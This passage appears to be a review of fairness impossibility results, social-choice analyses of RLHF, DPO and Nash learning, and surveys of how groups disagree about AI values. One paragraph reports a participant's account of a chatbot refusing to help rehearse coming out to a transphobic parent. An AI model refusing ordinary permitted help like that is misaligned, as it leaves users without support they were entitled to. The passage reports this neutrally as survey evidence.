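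Different uses of a model can require opposite treatment of the same information. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, whereas a doctor may need it to take sex or pregnancy into account, and a single model would have to serve both. Earlier work that Anthis and colleagues cite shows that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might be used on. Developers can't simply delete the sensitive information either. If a story says that Alice had an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting the mention of Portugal leaves readers without the reason.

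Chatbots can also make a fairness criterion irrelevant to the people it was meant to protect. A search engine might treat websites fairly by giving them comparable exposure. If a chatbot answers a question about roasting coffee without sending the user to any website, no site gets any exposure, so their exposure is equal.

These are good reasons to doubt any general claim that a language model is fair. They do not prove that fairness is impossible, as Anthis and colleagues acknowledge, and "intractable" describes the problem better than the "impossibility" in their title. A company that uses a language model only to screen applicants for one job can still compare error rates between groups if it has a credible measure of who would have done the job well. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models for specific uses like this one.

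Other researchers try to define fairness for one component of a system instead. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) examines reward models, which score a language model's outputs and so guide its training. Its criterion for fairness is that average scores should be nearly equal across social groups. Developers can test for this, but a reward model can pass and still make serious mistakes about individuals in every group.

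### From model properties to values

A trade-off between two properties of a model does not by itself establish a trade-off between the values those properties are supposed to represent. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, objects to inferring the second directly from the first. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes this kind of inference when it concludes from the impossibility results that practitioners must choose which ethical trade-offs to make.

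Fazelpour focuses on the conflicts between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability, roughly how well people can understand a model. Requiring fairness or interpretability excludes some of the available models, and the best of the remaining models can't be more accurate than the best of them all. It may be just as accurate, because many different models often perform about equally well. When accuracy does fall, Fazelpour gives three reasons why this may not mean a loss in the values people hold. These reasons are also relevant to conflicts between error rates, although they don't change the mathematics.

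The first is validity, meaning whether the measurements capture what people care about. Some health systems have used spending on patients as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still underestimate how ill they were. Making the predictions fairer might then appear to make them less accurate, but only as predictions of spending. A better measure of need could improve both fairness and the accuracy that matters to patients.

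Risk scores have a similar weakness, because the recorded outcome is usually a new arrest rather than a new crime. If police arrest people more readily in Eastside than in Westside for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The impossibility result still holds for arrests. For crimes, the conflict would disappear if the true rates were equal, and it would grow if they differed more than the arrest rates do.

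Composition concerns what happens when a model is one part of a larger system. Fazelpour imagines two equally common types of patient. Model 1 has an error score of 0.50 on both types, while Model 2 has 0.45 on the first and 0.65 on the second. A doctor has 0.75 on the first and 0.45 on the second. Used alone, Model 1 is better than Model 2, with an average of 0.50 against 0.55. But if each patient goes to either the doctor or the model, depending on which is better at that type, the average is 0.45 with Model 2 and 0.475 with Model 1. The hospital therefore makes more accurate decisions with Model 2, assuming that somebody can tell the two types apart and assign patients correctly.

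Chouldechova's equation still applies when a judge and a risk tool make decisions together, because those decisions have their own false positive and false negative rates. These rates deserve attention because a community has to live with the court's detentions. If judges often overrule the tool, the share of people the court wrongly detains may differ greatly from the share the tool wrongly labels.

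The last consideration is how a decision plays out over time. A bank might equalise approvals by lending to people from a disadvantaged group who can't repay. The approval figures look fairer at first, but the defaults damage those people's credit scores and may widen the original gap. An apparent sacrifice can also bring benefits later. Fazelpour cites research on workplace teams in which greater diversity reduces performance when a team is very homogeneous but improves it once the team is somewhat diverse.

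Base rates can change too, and the impossibility results take them as given. Suppose a support programme cut reoffending in Eastside from 50% to 35%, and the tool kept its PPV of 0.8 and FNR of 0.2. Eastside's false positive rate would fall from 20% to about 11% with no new false alarms in Westside, but it would still be more than twice Westside's 5%.

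## What mathematics shows about pooling the preferences of different groups

Measuring an error rate requires a correct answer, such as whether a defendant reoffended. When companies train a chatbot on people's preferences, there is often no correct answer. People's judgments may conflict, and training has to combine them into one way of behaving. Social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision, has studied this kind of problem since the 18th century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the theory shows about language models.

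### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of preference training, has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser, but usually not who chose.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which *a* beats *b* with probability σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 4 means 98%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
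3. Engineers train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the same model before this step. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is its old probability times *e*^(*kr*), rescaled so that the total is 1. The number *k* sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose raters choose answer *a* over answer *b* in 59% of comparisons. The fitted scores then differ by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives answer *a* 59% of the time when *k* = 1 and 97% of the time when *k* = 10.

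The disagreement disappears in the second step. A lead of 0.36 describes one person who mildly prefers *a* and often wavers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The real raters may include a large group who nearly always choose *a* and a smaller one who never do, but a reward model with one score per answer cannot represent both groups. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects lose the disagreement even earlier, because they replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting a model, which removes the other 41% from the data.

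Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still assumes a single set of scores, and in Gölz and colleagues' analysis it gives the same result.

### A majority and a minority who disagree

Whom this serves depends on how much people value each answer. Gölz and colleagues give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A person chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(β(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))), where β sets how reliably people choose what they value more. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the worse one 27% of the time if β is 1, and about once in 22,000 times if β is 10.

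The following hypothetical population has a majority that mildly prefers *a* and a minority that strongly prefers *b*.

| | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Chooses *a* when β = 10 | Chooses *a* when β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (60%) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 98% | 60% |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 1 | almost never | 27% |
| Everyone | 0.36 | 0.52 | 59% | 47% |

With β = 10, *a* wins 59% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although *b* has the higher average utility. Nearly everyone chooses predictably, so a mild preference counts almost as much as a strong one, and the larger group wins. With β = 1, *b* wins 53% of comparisons. People choose less reliably, but the minority, with its strong preference, chooses *b* more consistently than the majority chooses *a*, so the noisier choices reveal how strongly people feel. In this population, the winner changes when β is about 3.8.

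### Why one reward ranks answers as the Borda count does

With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer chosen at random. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, part of which Ernst Zermelo had already published in 1929.

At the best fit, no small change to any one score can improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero for an answer *y* gives

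Borda(*y*) = the average, over rivals *z*, of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The left side is how often *y* actually wins, and the right side is how often the reward model predicts it will win. The right side increases with *r*(*y*), so an answer that wins more often than another must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both have an average value of 1.33,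 and medium ones only 1. But under the Bradley-Terry model, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons and the others 49.8% each, so RLHF and DPO put medium first, even though only one group prefers medium summaries, and only slightly.

The result also depends on which competing answers the engineers include. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two answers are almost tied, and raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses their order, a problem that more data would not fix. The same team estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and treated the possible replies as candidates. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each reply came up for comparison could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it changed the top choice.

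Language models make this problem worse because they often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each counts as another competing answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. It works, but somebody has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as duplicates, which is hard to do neutrally if one community hears a difference in tone that another does not.

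### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure a method's losses by its distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model that the method produces from unlimited comparisons. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the example with β = 10, a model that always answers *a* has a ratio of 0.52/0.36, or 1.44, so any method that produces it has a distortion of at least 1.44.

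Unlike RLHF, Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It sets up a game in which two models each give an answer and people's preferences decide which answer wins. It trains the model towards a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time. If preferences are too mixed for any single answer to achieve this, the strategy is a random mixture of answers.

| | No limit on drift from the reference model | With a limit on drift |
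| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | between about β and β²/4 | grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unbounded |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The entries are approximations for large β. The exact figure for Nash learning is (β/2)(1 + *e*^−β)/(1 − *e*^−β), which is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.0 for β = 10. If people choose the worst answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the figure is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues call that "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

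No method can do better because very different populations can produce the same data. Suppose that β is 10, and that 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The strong preference of the few and the faint preference of the many cancel out, so comparisons between any two answers split 50–50. The data therefore can't identify the special answer, even though its average utility is five times that of any other. Choosing another answer loses only about 0.04 in average utility on a scale from 0 to 1, but nearly all of that loss falls on the 4.8%.

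RLHF does much worse under a limit on drift if raters mostly compared answers that the trained model can hardly use. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, where the limit almost rules out the most popular one, *c*. The model therefore has to choose between *a* and *b*, but raters mostly compared each with *c*. A tiny minority loves *b*, which is enough for *b* to beat *c* slightly more often than *a* does. The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*, even though the large majority gets some value from *a* and none from *b*. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares answers only with alternatives that the limit allows. The unbounded case arises when engineers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of independently.

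This may not happen often outside a proof. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with a cap on extreme scores and concludes, in its subtitle, that it is "a decent utilitarian aligner". The paper focuses on the cause of the exponential result, a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the model would give before RLHF. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second is better read as narrowing the original claim than as disputing it. The exponential bound is less of a concern for a developer who asks raters to compare the model's own answers than for one who reuses comparisons collected by someone else.

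Even optimal distortion doesn't protect a minority. When *a* and *b* are the only options, Nash learning picks the one that wins more than half of the comparisons. In the example with β = 10, it picks *a*, as RLHF does, and the minority gets nothing.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look at groups instead of the average. They show that a single reward model fits a blend of the groups' preferences, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the comparisons. If η is a group's share and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, the distance between the fitted reward and the group's own reward is at least

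ε(1 − η)/(4*D*),

where *D* is a limit on the size of the features that the reward model uses. They derive a similar bound for the trained language model. The smaller and more distinctive the group, the larger the guaranteed gap. The example with β = 10 shows why. The majority chooses *a* 98% of the time, the minority almost never, and the blend 59% of the time. That is 39 percentage points from the majority's behaviour and 59 from the minority's.

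This impossibility result proves less than its name suggests. The gap measures how far a group falls short of what a model trained for that group alone would give it. If groups want different things, any single model leaves such a gap for at least one of them, however fairly its designers treat them. The result is therefore better evidence that disagreement leaves some group worse off than that RLHF distributes the shortfall unfairly. An experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, gives more direct evidence about distribution. A majority of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and the trained model wrote very positive reviews without making them short.

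Their remedy has two parts. An algorithm sorts the judgments into groups by repeatedly guessing which group each belongs to and refitting a reward model for each group. The language model then learns to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, the same rule that favoured the lenient comment filter. Applied to the majority and minority above, with β = 10 and no limit on drift, the different rules give these results:

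| Rule | How often the model answers *a* | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF or Nash learning | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Follow a random rater each time | 59% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Maximise for the worst-off group | 57% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Maximise the average | 0% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Separate model for each group | 100% or 0% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

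Protecting the worst-off group gives the minority far more than RLHF does. Maximising the average would give the minority even more, because in this case it has the stronger preference. Protecting whichever group is worst off is therefore different from favouring minorities.

### What comparisons without names cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons cannot ensure that the option with the highest average utility is chosen when the data don't show who made which judgment. Suppose that everyone in a second population values *a* at 0.536 and *b* at 0.5. With β = 10, *a* again wins 59% of comparisons, so the two populations produce identical data, but *b* has the higher average utility in the first and *a* has it in the second.

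Knowing which judgments came from the same person helps distinguish the divided population from the lukewarm one. If each person judged the pair twice, independently each time, the two answers would agree 98% of the time in the divided population and 52% of the time in the lukewarm one. Shirali and colleagues use such linked judgments to estimate how much people disagree and correct DPO for it. The correction is only approximate, but the only information it needs about raters is which judgments came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, that hidden types of rater can be identified from rankings of three or more answers, which contain several judgments by one person, but not from single comparisons.

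This also limits MaxMin-RLHF, which has to infer its groups from the judgments. According to Gölz and colleagues, people can't be sorted into groups if each gives only one unlabelled comparison.

For methods like DPO that skip the reward model, Shirali and colleagues find a training objective that leads to the best model for the average user, given enough data. But even when the dataset includes judgments from every type of user, this objective uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any objective that leads to the best model for the average user must discard the disagreements. A developer can avoid discarding them by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires building and storing more models.

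Shirali and colleagues also object to the worst-off rule. Comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so adding 0.5 to both of the minority's utilities would change none of its choices. But it would change who counts as worst off, and the rule would then answer *a* 93% of the time instead of 57%. They prove that only a weighted average of the groups' utilities ranks answers the same way under all the utilities consistent with the comparisons. This is a good reason to distrust a worst-off rule based on comparisons alone, but it doesn't favor equal weights over other weights, and Shirali and colleagues themselves call the choice of aggregation a question of policy.

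### Which axioms do current methods break?

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, which are requirements a reasonable rule should meet. The weakest is unanimity, a form of the Pareto principle. It says that if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, *a* should get the higher score.

The Borda count meets this requirement, but real reward models may not, because they calculate scores from features and so can't score each answer independently. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three answers at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, which might represent their length. A linear reward multiplies the length by some number, so it can rank the longest or the shortest answer first, but never the middle one, even if every rater prefers it. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that standard fitting can violate unanimity even when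 each rater's own preferences are linear. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended this result to more flexible rewards.

Many theorists think a stronger axiom should hold, which is that an answer that beats every other answer head to head, called a Condorcet winner, should come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF can violate this axiom because the Borda count can. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Answer *a* is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 60% of the time. But *b* beats *a* 40% of the time and *c* every time, an average of 70%, so RLHF prefers *b*.

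Breaking the majority axiom here benefits the minority, which gets its first choice while the majority gets its second. Developers who enforced the axiom would deny the minority that first choice. Counting broken axioms would therefore be a poor way to audit whether a method harms small communities.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers *a*, *b*, *c*, then *b*, *c*, *a*, then *c*, *a*, *b*. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each two-thirds of the time. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show why no reward can fit these results in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each winner's score must exceed the loser's by ln 2, about 0.69, so the three differences add up to 2.08. But the differences between three scores must add up to zero around a cycle. RLHF will settle on scores that misrepresent some of the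 comparisons, whereas Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time.

Dong and colleagues add that a more detailed reward model can make this worse. It can distinguish answers that a crude model may treat as identical, but if those answers belong to a circle, it then has to rank them even though the population doesn't rank them consistently. In tests on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

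Nasipuri and colleagues propose fixing violations of unanimity and majority by adding a small correction to each answer's score. They look for the smallest corrections that respect every unanimous verdict and as many majority verdicts as possible when those verdicts form circles. New answers have no correction, so in practice a developer can use only the linear part of the reward. On real data from deliberations, a version that also penalises mistakes in the linear part broke the two axioms about 16% less often than standard fitting. This modest gain comes from enforcing majorities as well as unanimity.

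Other fixes don't require one answer for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe small sets of reward models that together reproduce how people's preferences are divided, so that a chatbot can show several answers or let the user choose a perspective. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that adapts to the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group and a region. Groups may overlap, and each gets the optimal distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. On human ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, versus 1.28 under Nash learning. Developers must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. Like separate filter settings, the method can't help people who have to share one answer, such as a committee.

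### Worst cases, comparable utilities and honest raters

A distortion bound describes the worst possible population, and distortion may be lower in actual populations. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tests this on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. It shows that, under certain assumptions, RLHF on pooled data has the same effect on everyone's welfare as following a randomly chosen rater each time. This is the case *k* = 1 in the earlier example, before stronger optimisation exaggerates the majority's lead.

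In theory, following a random rater can lose almost all of the attainable welfare when a small group cares intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. That pattern did not arise in any of the four datasets, and the loss was limited. This is reassuring about averages, but the researchers described each option by at most 20 features, so an intense preference about anything else would not show up.

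Among the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers, some were worse off under RLHF, under a random rater and even under the rule that maximises average welfare than if the system had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore calculate the highest average welfare possible when no person, or no group, may fall below a set floor. The solution is again a weighted average, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below the floor. A stricter floor lowers average welfare more, and most of that loss comes from a few people whose preferences conflict with everyone else's. Here a developer chooses the floor, and the welfare weights follow from it.

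As in the comment-filter example, all these averages require comparing utilities between people, and some philosophers deny that such comparisons are meaningful. The Bradley-Terry analysis also assumes that everyone chooses with the same reliability. With β = 1, the minority in the example got its way because its choices were more consistent than the majority's. If its members were rating in a second language and their β was only 0.25, answer *a* would win 53% of comparisons, although nobody's utilities had changed. A method that infers strength of feeling from consistency will underestimate how strongly people feel in communities whose members find the rating task harder.

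Raters may also have reasons to misreport. If developers asked people for their utilities and maximised the average, the majority could claim to value *a* at 1 and *b* at 0. The reported averages would be 0.6 and 0.4, and *a* would win. Following a random rater removes this incentive, because a rater can only name an answer and does best by naming the one they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF also removes it in the limit where raters' choices are fully consistent, provided that preferences are linear and the training questions resemble those the model will face. However, comparisons reveal least about how strongly raters feel when their choices are fully consistent.

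## What surveys show about how far groups disagree

How much a group loses when developers pool its preferences with other people's depends partly on how far the groups disagree, which has to be measured. The measurement has to include disagreement within each group as well as the difference between their averages. Suppose two equally large groups rate the importance of privacy from 0 to 100. The groups average 60 and 65, and both have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, there is a 43% chance that the person from the lower-average group rates privacy higher. The difference between the groups makes up only 1.5% of the total variation, so giving each group its own privacy setting would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place.

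### AI practitioners and the American public

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After dropping respondents who failed more than one attention check, they analysed the answers of 516, 607 and 140 respectively. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may care more about ethics than other practitioners do.

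Respondents first picked the five most important of 12 values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, social good, dignity, solidarity, inclusiveness and sustainability. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. A later cross-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that citizens generally put safety ahead of innovation, though how strongly varied by country and by what the AI was for.

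Respondents then rated seven of the values for particular systems, such as one that screens loan applicants or recommends films. Finally, they had to choose between values, for example whether developers should favour fairness or performance if treating everyone equally made a system's predictions less accurate. Majorities in all three samples put privacy ahead of performance and safety ahead of autonomy. Respondents disagreed most about fairness and performance, and the representative sample split almost evenly.

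The table shows which factors predicted answers about fairness when the others were held constant. Importance appears to be scored from 0 to 1, and the choice from −1 (fairness) to 1 (performance). An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| | Importance of fairness | Performance over fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film recommendations, not bank loans | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Medical diagnosis, not bank loans | −0.03* | +0.38 |
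| AI practitioner, not general public | −0.06 | −0.09* |
| Woman, not man | +0.05 | +0.06* |
| Black, not white | +0.08 | −0.11* |
| More liberal politics | +0.06 | −0.23 |
| Experience of discrimination | 0.00* | +0.02* |

Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to do so, which Jakesch and colleagues call surprising. However, people who reported discrimination more often put fairness ahead of privacy, and they rated performance as less important. The wording may also matter, because the questionnaire described a fair system as one that "treats all people equally", and someone who wants a system to make up for past disadvantage might not recognise their own idea of fairness in that description. The team didn't ask how different groups understood the values.

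Political differences also account for about 27% of the gap in how the practitioners and the representative sample evaluated fairness. Among the practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the sample.

Disagreement within the groups was much larger than disagreement between them. The biggest gap between practitioners and the public in the importance ratings was 0.10, for accountability, while a person's rating typically differed by 0.24 from the prediction for people with the same recorded characteristics. The type of system, the sample, demographics, politics and experience together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in importance ratings, and 3% to 8% of the variation in choices between values. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because each person rated each value only once. The type of system usually mattered more than who was answering. For many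 people, whether fairness ranks above performance apparently depends on what the system does, such as lending money or suggesting a film.

### Value profiles and countries

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses provisional answers to the long-running World Values Survey from 40,960 people in 24 countries. One question asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 83% of respondents chose one or the other, and most of the rest had not heard of AI.

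Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49.1% in the least favourable profile to 62.2% in the most favourable. They report that most of the variation lies inside the profiles, and these two figures are enough to show how much. Differences between profiles would count for most if everyone belonged to one of the two extreme profiles, in about equal numbers. The average would then be 55.65%, and the share of the variation between profiles would be

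0.0655² / (0.5565 × 0.4435) ≈ 1.7%,

where 0.0655 is half the distance between the two profiles. At least 98% of the disagreement is therefore between people with the same profile. Other ways of sorting the respondents produced noticeably different profiles, so the figure applies to these eleven and not to every possible division.

A small share of the variation can still matter in politics. If the people in each profile voted on whether AI is good for humanity, a clear majority in one profile would say yes and a narrow majority in another would say no.

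The same value can also be related to opinions of AI differently in different profiles. More secular reasoning went with a better opinion of AI among people the researchers call secular moderate pluralists, but there were signs of the opposite among people who trust institutions and join civic groups. It would therefore be hard to guess a person's opinion of AI just from knowing that they were secular.

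In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) directly measured how people want AI to behave, rather than their opinions about AI in general. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), who chose between four answers to everyday requests to a chatbot. Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that explain many of the differences between countries in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The four answers were one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Llama 3.3, a language model made by Meta, where most of the team worked.

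The five countries had very similar distributions of preferences, and each contained people at both ends of both dimensions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were so ordinary. People who disagree about religion or abortion may still want similar help with writing a wedding toast.

They also gave the requests to 21 language models current in early 2025. In English, nearly all the models gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

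The spread inside each country is probably smaller than it looks, because the team calculated each person's scores from only a few choices. Each person saw 20 requests, about seven of which tested each dimension, and the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the default answer. Americans did so 61% of the time, which leaves about three choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random between the other three answers, three times, would end up in the top or bottom third of the scale 74% of the time. A country full of such people would have an average near the middle and many people on both sides, much like the pattern the team found. Real disagreement within countries is probably still larger than disagreement between them, because the differences between countries on these dimensions were so small, but these scores are a poor guide to its size.

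Leaving out the default answers also affects the comparison with the models, because the default was usually secular or self-expressive. When the team included these answers, people's preferences moved towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. How often people chose the default ranged from 61% in the United States to 35% in India. This difference could reflect values, or just how well the default answers read in each language.

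The same team's Community Alignment dataset may help separate steady preferences from chance. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests.

### One word for several values

People in different groups may name the same value and still want a system to do different things. The best evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which links the survey answers of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries to their conversations with chatbots. Participants rated how important various qualities are in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants disagreed much more about whether a model should be aligned with values at all,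 where the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26.

Participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts these answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. The figure for truthfulness is much lower than the near-universal support for factuality in the ratings because it counts only participants who brought up truthfulness without being asked about it.

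People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A few wanted to hear unpopular claims without "political correctness". On a question where nearly all experts agree, an answer that gives dissenters equal space might please the first group and mislead the second. One participant, who presumably also wanted the truth, asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct answers as propaganda.

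People disagreed more openly about safety restrictions. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them, and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant described a model that refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. That participant and the restriction's designers may both have wanted to protect vulnerable users but disagreed about whether refusing does so.

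Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also compared groups in an analysis they describe as exploratory. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to mention truthfulness, and people with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely. By the same reasoning as for the value profiles, a 13-point gap can account for less than 2% of the variation in who mentions truthfulness. All these figures depend on how a reader sorts short written answers, and two people who independently sorted a sample agreed only moderately (0.49, corrected for chance).

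### What people ask for and what they choose

After the survey, PRISM's participants talked to some of 21 language models on topics of their choice and rated up to four competing answers to their opening message. The qualities they had called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. *Drift* (2025) reports a similar result. Given participants' descriptions of themselves and their stated preferences, GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted which of two answers they preferred about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

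A gender difference can appear in what people write about AI but not in the answers they prefer. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to write that they wanted a helpful, friendly or caring AI. But *HumT DumT* (2025) found no statistically significant differences by gender, race, age or familiarity with language models in how human-like the participants' preferred answers sounded. Friendly and human-like are not quite the same, and the study could have missed a small difference. Still, a developer who relied on what participants wrote might build a warmer chatbot for women than their choices would justify.

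Choices are not a perfect guide either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found two in which the participant preferred the answer with the most factual errors. These participants probably didn't notice the errors.

Surveys can also miss a preference when none of the answers they offer reflect it. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model produced four answers independently, only about 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When they asked the model for four answers that "represent diverse values", 60% did. Researchers who used only independently produced answers could easily conclude that hardly anyone wants a traditional one.

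The PRISM ratings differ somewhat between groups. One of the 21 models ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people drawn at random varied a great deal, with many of the top ten models about equally likely to do well, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. Disagreement also persisted among people who asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues don't report how much of the total variation is between groups and how much is within them, so PRISM is better evidence that individuals vary widely than it is for any exact comparison of the two.

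### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

Developers have begun to use surveys to revise their rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about them. OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, a document that describes how the company's models should behave, and compared those rankings with the participants'.

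People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As with truthfulness, people disagreed more about where to draw the line than about whether honesty or fairness matters.

The 80% measures agreement with the Model Spec, so it shows little about how far the participants agreed with each other. A tenth of them could have agreed with the rankings only half the time, and the average would still be 80% if the rest agreed 83% of the time. The company did not publish a comparison of the variation between groups and the variation within them. The ranking model may also have raised the agreement, because it had already been trained on human preference data.

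OpenAI's staff and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Some proposals clarified a rule whose intention participants already shared, and others would have changed a principle. The company adopted some, postponed others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the rules with the most authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something the company is still investing in.

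The exercise could do little for a minority because OpenAI designed it to find preferences "shared across the crowd". OpenAI left disagreement among participants to later research, and acknowledges that no single default will suit everyone where people's values conflict.

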